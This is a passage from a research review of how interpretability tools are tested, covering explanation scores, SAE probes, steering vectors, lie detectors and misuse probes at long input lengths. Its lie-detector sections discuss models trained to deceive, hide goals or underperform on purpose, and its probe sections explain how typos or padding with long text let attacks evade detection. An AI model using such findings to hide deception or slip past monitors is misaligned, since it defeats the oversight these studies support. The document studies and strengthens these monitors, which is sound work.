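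Chen's first rule answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages, was 0.979. Language models given the explanations scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software and infer a random seed. If the marks in non-activating passages fall at random positions, the rule scores 0.880, only slightly better than the language models. A second rule doesn't depend on the seed. It counts the marks, which average 3.6 in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones, and it scored 0.969.

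Moving the peak away from the centre doesn't remove every clue. A few newer runs on Neuronpedia use 127-token passages with the peak anywhere. The centre rule scored only 0.552 on these, but a rule that counts marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of EleutherAI's software always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The software also tested each feature's explanation on 50 passages, ten of which the explaining model had already seen, so the test data weren't fully held out.

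A different weakness of OpenAI's 2023 data is that a correlation over all tokens gives a lot of credit for picking the right passages, even if the simulator can't tell which tokens matter. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on each neuron's five top passages and none elsewhere, which gave an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4, the original simulator, got 0.160 with the explanations.

None of this shows that the language models used the clues. The models mostly answered correctly on the rare fuzzing passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such passages per model. GPT-4's input did not show which passages came first. The evidence is mixed on whether models respond to the number of marks.

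### What remained on natural passages

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, and asked simulators to predict activations on them. The simulators included Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Chen also trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages. The table gives average correlations between predicted and true activations.

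| Predictor | Neuronpedia passages | Natural passages |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: only the centre token is active | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Jev | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Small scorer trained on Neuronpedia passages | 0.53 | 0.19 |

On Neuronpedia's passages, the centre rule beat every model. On natural passages it was useless, and the best single position for all features reached only 0.015. Jev and Llama still scored far higher with the right explanations than with shuffled ones, which gave them 0.013 and 0.019. Jev also beat a much stronger baseline that uses the true activations to pick the best position separately for each feature, while Llama only tied with it. Two open models of the same type as Jev failed even the comparison with shuffled explanations. A version of the small scorer trained without explanations kept 83 percent of the original's score on Neuronpedia's passages,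 so the original had learned mostly from the passages themselves.

The drop in Jev's score from 0.48 to 0.33 can't be attributed to the position clue alone, because the natural passages were also longer and half of them were random text, compared with a fifth of Neuronpedia's. The ranking of features was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets, and a test planned in advance didn't show that the clue had reordered them. That test used one scorer and 49 features, so it could have missed a partial reordering. As with the ImageNet classifiers, the scores may be better for comparing explanations than for measuring how good each one is.

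Chen recommends printing every reported score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. To remove the clues from fuzzing, the software could copy the pattern of marks from activating passages onto non-activating ones. Chen proves that rules based only on the marks would then do no better than chance, but hasn't built such a test.

### What top-activating examples can show

Top examples are good evidence of what a feature responds to most strongly in a particular collection of text. For some uses, these are the right examples to study. Suppose a company uses a feature as an alarm for a topic and sets the threshold so high that only the strongest activations trigger it. The share of passages above the threshold that concern the topic then estimates how often an alarm is justified on similar text. Top examples can also refute an explanation. The Wikipedia sentences were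 enough to show that "questions about songs" didn't describe neuron 221 in general.

High explanation scores are weak evidence that a trained model has learned a concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models.

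The company also can't use top examples to learn how many relevant passages the alarm misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this by having a language model write new passages similar to a feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People judged 79 percent of the new passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples themselves, so the failures weren't due to poor passages. The 82 features are 6 percent of the high-scoring ones, a fairly small share, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled, mainly because these were rarely active or didn't respond to shortened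 versions of their own examples.

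## Probes and steering vectors tested on more datasets

A probe can get the labels right by using clues that merely correlate with them, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did in language inference. Its accuracy can therefore be misleading, even though probes look easier to score than verbal explanations because every test example has a label.

### A probe that learned the word "not"

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that tells true statements from false ones. She collects true sentences such as "Paris is in France" and makes a false version of each by adding "not". Suppose also that the model's activations contain a truth signal, +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and a stronger wording signal, +2 without "not" and −2 with it. The probe adds the two signals and classifies a sentence as true if the total is positive.

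| Sentence | Truth signal | Wording signal | Total | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +2 | +3 | true (right) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −2 | −3 | false (right) |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +2 | +1 | true (wrong) |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −2 | −1 | false (wrong) |

The researcher's data contain only the first two kinds of sentence, so the probe scores 100 percent on held-out examples, however many she adds. It scores 50 percent on an equal mix of all four kinds. The probe does use the truth signal, but truth and wording predicted the label equally well in its training data, so training did not favor truth. Training on all four kinds would favor it, because "not" would no longer predict the label.

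This happens with real probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which truth probes misclassified negated versions of their own training sentences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An SAE feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, and an ordinary probe trained on the same data also responded most to punctuation.

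### SAE probes on 113 datasets

If each SAE feature stands for one concept, a probe trained on a few features (an SAE probe) might need fewer examples than an ordinary probe and be less affected by misleading data. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which the sae-probes metric in Chanin's audit also uses. The tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

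Their "quiver of arrows" design tests what SAE probes add for someone who already has other methods. For each dataset, the researcher trains five ordinary kinds of probe, picks the one with the best score on validation data, and records its score on separate test data. She then repeats the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. She would pick the SAE probe, and her test score would fall by 0.02. If she chose by test score instead, adding a method could never lower her result, so even a useless method would look harmless or slightly helpful.

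With plenty of training data, the selection procedure chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain when training data were scarce or the two classes were very unequal in size, although the procedure chose them on as many as 40 datasets. When some training labels were wrong, the validation labels were wrong too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

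They also changed the inputs of eight datasets, for instance by translating them, and logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe on the changed inputs. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limit.

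The earlier advantage may have disappeared because the single dataset behind it happened to suit SAEs, which Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to it. It may also have disappeared because the 2024 work gave SAE probes information from every token, while the main experiments here used only the last one. SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets with only the last token and on 19.6 percent with all tokens. When the ordinary probes also got a good way to combine information across tokens, the SAE share fell to 8.7 percent.

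These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets (the paper mentions 60, which can't produce them), so the changes rest on few cases. The evidence against a consistent advantage is still strong because the result held across several conditions, but it applies to averages, not to every dataset. For example, on a grammar dataset with many doubtful labels, a single SAE feature classified the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did, as judged by a majority vote of three language models.

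### Features for unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked at the concept of whether a question can be answered from the information given. This concept takes different forms in different tasks, whereas translation changes only the wording of a task. In SQuAD, a reading dataset, a question is unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer. In their equation task, the model might be given values for n and u and asked to compute n times t. In their celebrity task, it is asked the age of an actor who may be famous or unknown.

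They searched for the best features on 2,000 SQuAD examples and tested them on the other datasets. The best features were about 80 percent accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90 percent for an ordinary probe. Several features also did well on equations, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the ordinary probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Choosing features on BoolQ instead could make the results much worse, perhaps because its builders had created all the unanswerable examples by pairing passages with questions from similar examples.

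An earlier layer had good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. So poor transfer doesn't mean that the SAE lacks a suitable feature. The usual search procedure can't identify from one dataset which features will work on others, and combining several top features didn't fix that.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Probe scores at least count every mistake, but a steering vector's average effect, the usual score, can hide the prompts it pushes the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses an example in which the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. A vector for short-sighted behaviour should push it towards the 10 dollars. The effect on prompt $x$ is

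$$\Delta(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m(x)$$

where $m$ is the logit of the short-sighted answer minus the logit of the patient one. If $\Delta$ is negative, the vector has pushed the model the wrong way, and the prompt is "anti-steerable". Suppose the effect is +2 on five prompts and −1 on five others. The average is +0.5, which sounds like modest success, but the vector failed on half the prompts.

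*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how reliably steering vectors work, using 40 datasets and two models that are long outdated. In several datasets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Part of the reason was the multiple-choice format. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", and in some datasets towards "B" than "A". These biases remained even though the training examples contained each answer equally often.

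When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, steering became only somewhat weaker on average. The datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for one model and 0.69 for the other.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by testing steering vectors on 36 datasets with one of the same models, Llama 2 7B. They wrote the training prompts in seven ways. With each, steering had a positive average effect but shifted the model's output in the wrong direction on about a third of the test prompts. That share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst.

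A steering vector's average effect can be positive and highly significant even if the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on a third of prompts. As a rough calculation, if the effects are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a third of them are negative when $\mu = 0.43\sigma$. With 500 test prompts, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{500} = 0.045\sigma$, so the average is nearly ten standard errors above zero.

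The 50 percent figure could mean that the vector doesn't control the behaviour, since a vector whose effects were pure noise would also push about half the prompts the wrong way. For some datasets, though, Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of prompts, one of which moved the wrong way, and noise around zero wouldn't produce that. The figure also counts tiny shifts. If $m$ falls from 3.0 to 2.8, the probability of the wanted answer (out of the two) drops only from 95 to 94 percent.

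Braun and colleagues found that steering was less reliable when the differences between paired activations in the training data pointed in many directions, and when the training activations for the two answers overlapped along the vector. According to the later thesis, which is the source of the dollar example, adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that don't correspond to a single direction.

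Training a steering vector on more examples makes it more stable, but not necessarily reliable. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied so much from sample to sample that Braun and colleagues couldn't compare the seven prompt styles. With 200 to 500, vectors from different samples had cosine similarities above 0.99. But vectors trained on 250 examples still shifted a third of the prompts in the wrong direction. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and that share could be quite different for ordinary written answers.

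### Lie detectors and the kind of lie

A lie detector, in this research, is usually a probe meant to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. Many early tests simply instructed the model to lie. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, varied both the model's reason for lying and what the lie was about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other data and tested them on four parts of *Liars' Bench*. The table gives AUROC using activations from two thirds of the way through a 24-billion-parameter model. The last two columns use activations recorded after the question "Was your last response deceptive?".

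| What the model lies about | Probe on the answer | Probe after follow-up question | Same, but trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game where it must convince the user | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it learned to keep secret | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

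An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. The probe rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87 percent of the time. The last column shows that the activations do differ between lies and honest answers, but a probe trained on one kind of lie doesn't find the difference in another. (The scores in that column aren't proof of lie detection either, since each of those probes could have learned some clue peculiar to its own dataset.)

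The models in such tests may also not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. It also found errors in the labels of one *Liars' Bench* setting. Low scores on such models could therefore result from flaws in the test.

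Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models whose written reasoning contains hidden beliefs that their answers contradict. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies told under instruction, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the new models, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models with readable beliefs. The researchers also corrected an error in how an earlier study had set its alarm threshold, which lowered that study's main result, a detection rate of at least 96 percent at 1 percent false alarms, to 73.2 percent.

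### Eight earlier probes and a flat-earther

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Their dataset has 8,916 responses, half of them false answers in character and half true answers from the ordinary assistant. Most of the earlier probes separated the two fairly well. But every false answer came with an instruction to play a character, and no true one did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction, just as the toy probe recognised "not".

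The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also built a test in which following an instruction conflicts with telling the truth. The model has to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe's training data contained | Different instructions | Same instruction | Brackets test |
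|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Scenes where a character has a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false facts in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

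The two earlier probes that barely changed had training data in which the prompt didn't reveal the label. Even they failed the brackets test, rating the obedient wrong answer as more truthful almost every time. The new probe's training data included questions with an order to answer falsely, for which the obedient answer was the untruthful one.

Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since its builders designed the training data to remove that clue. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, though von Klinski and colleagues expect that other clues remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for misleading clues but scored 0.17 on the characters under a shared instruction.

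Whether these are all failures depends on what the detector is for. The researchers count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, because it could mislead a user whether or not the deception is deliberate. Someone looking only for deliberate deception might not want the detector to flag a model that plays a flat-earther on request.

### One probe for each type of deception

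If lies differ this much, researchers could build several detectors. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The training activations came from a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, and they found that the choice of pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance. They then wrote pairs for specific types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

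A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on validation data, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic as a forecast. The researchers chose each probe after seeing the test scores of 23 candidates, so the result is subject to the winner's curse. They call it a ceiling, and their experiments on synthetic data suggest that probes can reach it when the type of deception is known in advance. A company might know the type if it monitors for one specific threat, but if it is worried about deception in general, it wouldn't know which probe to use.

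### FIBS and the case for more varied training data

The opposite response is to train one detector on many kinds of lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*, drawn from 28 families of examples, including games, tool use and long conversations. They tested probes trained on these transcripts on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong monitoring model did.

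These agents differ a lot from the training examples, so the result is evidence that probes can generalise. Performance was still improving at the full dataset size. But every smaller training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the experiment shows the value of more examples per family and doesn't measure the value of adding more families.

The probes also did well on most of eight models, seven that Cooney and colleagues had trained and one new one. On five of them, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperforms at maths. But a simple baseline, the model's probability of admitting that it hadn't answered truthfully, had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

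Models that avoid politically sensitive facts provide a more natural test, because no researcher trained them to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that probes detect lies in such models effectively and with little compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues took 90 questions from that work, and all their probes scored at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. However, they kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and leaving out doubtful cases makes any detector look better.

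Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that nearly all their training data come from simple evaluations or from settings unrealistic for a deployed model. The probe also remains weak when the model changes character. One model secretly promoted a cloud provider to business customers only. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials to those customers, but only 2 percent of the same denials when the model was talking to a free user. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user.

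### Typing errors

Much smaller changes can also weaken a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 public datasets to train a probe that detects malicious messages, such as attempts to override a model's instructions, from the activations at the end of the user's message. On clean text, it caught 97.4 percent of malicious messages at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It caught 85.4 percent after the messages were given an average of 3.3 ordinary typing slips each, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting it alone would have hidden the drop in detection.

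The model itself usually interpreted the misspelled messages correctly. A typing error changes the activations sharply at the affected token, but less than 15 percent of the change remains about ten tokens later. The typing errors in this test were mostly near the end of the message, close to the position where the probe takes its input.

The proposed repair uses that distance. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and the probe reads the activations at its end. The system then discards the added text and lets the model answer the original message. A probe trained this way caught 98.7 percent of attacks with typing errors, compared with 93.8 percent for one trained on misspelled examples. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a point, but between 3.8 and 16.8 points when every second word contained an error. These detection rates all come from one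 model with 8 billion parameters.

David and colleagues also tested the probes on datasets left out of training, without adding typing errors. On the seven that contained both harmless and malicious messages, the original probe caught only 38.9 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and the added text raised this to 47.2 percent. Messages from unfamiliar sources reduced detection far more than typing errors did, and the added text recovered only a small part of the loss.

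## Tools tested on inputs longer than those they were built on

Longer inputs can weaken a probe much more than typing errors can. In a 2026 study at Google DeepMind, a probe that missed 10 percent of short attacks missed 88 percent of long ones. Some current models accept inputs of a million tokens, but researchers build and test many interpretability tools on texts of about a thousand tokens or fewer.

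### Averages dilute and maximums accumulate

Many probes score every token and then combine these scores into one for the whole message. The two simplest methods, taking the average and taking the maximum, fail in opposite directions as messages get longer.

Suppose a probe scores every token in a message and flags the message if the average score is above zero. It gives +5 to each token in a request for help with a cyberattack and −1 to every other token. If the request takes up 200 tokens of a 1,000-token message, the average is $(200 \times 5 - 800)/1000 = +0.2$, so the probe flags the message. In a message of 900,000 tokens, the same 200 tokens are 0.02 percent of the total and the average is −0.999, so the probe misses the request. A harmless message would average −1. For the probe to flag the longer message, each of the 200 tokens would need a score of about 4,500.

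An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a long input can still dilute the attack. If each attack token gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack has 83 percent of the total weight in the short message but only 0.4 percent in the long one.

Averaging also weakens what a probe can learn from a long example. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compare averaging over tokens with taking the maximum in networks that detect false statements in a model's answers. They assume that only $s$ of an answer's $T$ tokens carry information. The squared gradient, which determines how strongly one example can change the network, is then on the order of $(T/s)^2$ times larger with the maximum than with the average. For 10 informative tokens out of 1,000, it is about 10,000 times larger. They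 caution that this alone doesn't prove that a network using the maximum trains faster.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but it gives every harmless token a chance to set off a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless message of $n$ tokens triggers a false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

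For $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 percent at 1,000 tokens and 59 percent at 900,000. Keeping it at 1 percent for a 900,000-token message would require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 90 million. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the effective number of tokens is smaller and the real increase is less steep. Still, the problem is hard to detect in a test on short messages. The probe would look excellent on a thousand harmless messages of 1,000 tokens, with one false alarm on average.

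### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained every probe except one, used for comparison, without long prompts, and set each probe's threshold on separate validation data that also contained none. The short attacks in the tests had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long prompts averaged more than 900,000.

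| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Sum of 10 maximums | 15% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Sum of 20 maximums | 10% | 0.0% | 82% |
| Rolling window | 9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
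| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes make the cleanest comparison because they are trained in the same way. For the second one, Kramár and colleagues changed only how the finished probe combines its token scores. Misses fell from 99 to 1.7 percent, and false alarms rose from 0.5 to 14 percent. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect most long attacks, and the plain average lost it. (The text of the paper describes the attention probe as flagging too many long prompts, but its results show the opposite.)

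The fifth probe scores tokens in 20 ways, takes the maximum for each, and adds the maximums. It flagged 1.1 percent of ordinary short prompts and 82 percent of harmless long ones. The version with ten maximums flagged 8 percent of the long prompts. Each extra maximum adds another way for stray tokens to raise the total, but the two probes also have different thresholds and random seeds, so the number of maximums may not explain the whole gap.

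### An overall score that nearly hides the failure

Kramár and colleagues rank the probes by a weighted average of nine error rates. This average is 3.53 percent for the attention probe and 2.64 percent for the rolling-window probe. A reader who saw only these two numbers would think the probes were fairly similar.

The printed totals fit a weight of 50 for each of the two false-alarm rates on ordinary prompts (short and long) and a weight of 2 for each of the other seven error rates. The weights add up to 114, so missing 87.88 percent of long attacks adds only

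$$\frac{2 \times 87.88}{114} \approx 1.5$$

percentage points to the attention probe's total. The rolling-window probe avoids nearly all of this, but it loses about half of the advantage again because it raises more false alarms on ordinary prompts. The paper states a weight of 5 for missed attacks, not 2. With that weight, the totals would be about 7.3 and 4.2 percent, which is a clearer difference but still doesn't suggest that one probe misses seven out of eight long attacks.

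A company has good reason to weight false alarms heavily, since nearly all of its users are harmless. By the same measure, a probe that missed no long attacks but flagged 6.5 percent of harmless long prompts scored 4.50 percent, which is worse than the attention probe's score. That ranking may be right for a service where few people send long prompts. But an attacker who knows about the weakness can add a lot of text, and an average over past traffic doesn't account for that.

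A benchmark without long inputs would have made the wrong probe look slightly better. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, where the training and test examples are of the same kind. On those datasets, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling-window probe had 0.979.

### Two repairs

The rolling-window probe averages over only ten neighbouring tokens at a time and then takes the highest of these averages:

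$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. An attack of 200 tokens completely fills many windows, so the text around it can't lower their averages, however long the message is. A single harmless token with a high score usually has nine lower-scoring neighbours, which pull the average down unless nearly all the attention weight falls on that token. False alarms can still accumulate over 900,000 windows, but each one is much less likely. This probe missed 3.0 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts, although its training included no long prompts.

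The other fix is to train on long inputs. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3 percent and flagged 1.2 percent, so the design can handle long prompts if it is trained on some. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out.

It isn't clear that long training is more accurate than the rolling window. The paper gives inconsistent counts of its long attacks, but most of the percentages fit a total of 231, which would make 3.0 percent seven misses. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 231 is 1.5 to 6.1 percent, and the 1.3 percent figure is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues also chose the rolling-window probe for further work after seeing these test results, so its figures may be slightly too favorable.

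All the long prompts were synthetic. The researchers took a short request, had Gemini suggest related code repositories on GitHub, and added the code until the prompt was close to the maximum length. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository. This is a good test of whether a probe can find a short attack in a lot of code, but not of whether it can find an attack spread over hundreds of pages. Harmless novels or chat logs could also produce more or fewer false alarms than harmless code.

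### What else changes with length

The long attacks in the Gemini study also came from a different set of harmful requests than the short ones, so length alone doesn't explain the rise from 10 to 88 percent. The requests in the long attacks can't have been much harder to recognise, though, since several other probes caught nearly all of them.

In other studies, length is harder to separate from the kind of text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained linear probes to detect when a model makes up names, dates and other specifics. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was less than 0.05. Each name or date gets its own score, the maximum over its few tokens, so dilution can't be the cause. The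 paper attributes the gap to differences in the data, since a trivia answer contains one claim that is easy to check, while a long answer mixes true and false claims on one topic. Adding more trivia answers to the training data didn't close the gap.

How a probe combines tokens can substantially affect its performance even on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens. AUROC was 0.952 for a probe that reads only the last token, 0.885 for one that takes the maximum over tokens, and 0.853 for one that averages over all tokens. Researchers who tested only the averaging probe, and only on long texts, might have blamed length for a problem that also occurs in short ones.

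The model itself may also get worse at the task on longer inputs. *DySCO* (2026) gave language models a long list of connections between points and asked for a path from one point to another. Each step had only one possible continuation, so the task stayed equally simple as the list grew. Accuracy per step still fell from nearly perfect to about 20 percent at 32,000 tokens. In the Gemini study, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the prompts as text and classified them directly. It missed 11 percent of short attacks and 55 percent of long ones.

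This makes faithfulness scores hard to compare across lengths. Suppose researchers retest the circuit from the earlier example, which had a faithfulness of 0.80, on long prompts. The full model's logit difference drops from 4.0 to 0.6 and the circuit's from 3.3 to 0.7, while the fully ablated model's stays at 0.5. The formula now gives $(0.7 - 0.5)/(0.6 - 0.5) = 2.0$, although the gap between the circuit and the full model has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.1. Researchers therefore need to report the model's own performance at each length alongside the tool's score.

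Varying training length and test length independently can isolate the effect. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) did this with language models trained to predict neuron activations. It used training lengths from 16 to 128 tokens and test lengths up to 512, kept the amount of training data fixed, and reported results by token position. Models trained on longer texts lost accuracy more slowly as the test texts got longer, even when the researchers measured test length as a multiple of training length. The experiment covered only five neurons in one layer, and 512 tokens is still short, but the design would also work for probes and SAEs.

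### Sparse autoencoders beyond their training length

The first clear warning about SAEs and input length came from a 2024 test on GPT-2 Small. Researchers took a set of public SAEs trained on 128-token passages, ran 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text through the model in 1,024-token passages, and measured the SAEs' performance at each position.

The SAEs worked normally up to about position 128. Beyond it, reconstruction errors and the number of active features rose sharply, so the SAEs were neither accurate nor sparse. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also made the model much worse at predicting the next token. The problem was worst in the early layers, while at least one late layer did not degrade much until about position 200.

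Topic and style can't explain the breakdown, because the test text came from the same kind of source as the training text. The overall size of the activations can't explain it either, because it hardly changed with position. One likely cause is that GPT-2 adds a different vector to the activations at each position, and the SAEs were not trained on activations containing the vectors for positions after 128. This explains the failure well at the very start of the model, where the activations are the sum of a token vector and a position vector, but less convincingly in later layers, where the position vector is only a small part of the total.

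The SAEs in *Llama Scope* (2024) held up much better, which shows that SAEs don't have to break down beyond their training length. Their training texts had at most 1,024 tokens, and the test used 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the average reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The increase had levelled off by the end of the documents. The SAEs may have held up partly because Llama models don't add a position vector to the activations. The long documents also came from a different collection than the training data, so their content could account for some of the 12 percent increase in error.

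Position seems to have little effect on reconstruction within the training length. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trained an SAE on contexts of 1,024 tokens and found that the SAE's reconstruction measures varied by less than 5 percent between positions 10 and 1,000. This is reassuring for short texts, but the GPT-2 SAEs would also have done well in a test that stopped at position 128.

Most recent SAE work in which the lengths are stated still stays at or below about a thousand tokens:

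- McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. They measured reconstruction on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same distribution as the training text.
- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) ran its probing tests on 113 tasks with a limit of 1,024 tokens.
- *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The model read each chunk separately and started counting positions from the beginning again, so the activations contained nothing from earlier chunks.

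*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers SAEs for seven Qwen models, doesn't give a sequence length in its training section, so users can't tell from that section at what input length the untested range begins.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 accepts 128,000 tokens, about 125 times as many as the test sequences contained. *Generating Dialogues from Egocentric Instructional Videos for Task Assistance* (2025) reports in an appendix that five of every six layers in this model let a token draw directly only on the most recent 1,024 tokens. A test sequence of 1,024 tokens fits entirely within that window, so the standard test never includes activations from positions where most layers can no longer draw directly on the start of the text. These SAEs may work well at such positions, as those for Llama mostly did, but this still needs to be tested.

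### Tracing circuits in long prompts

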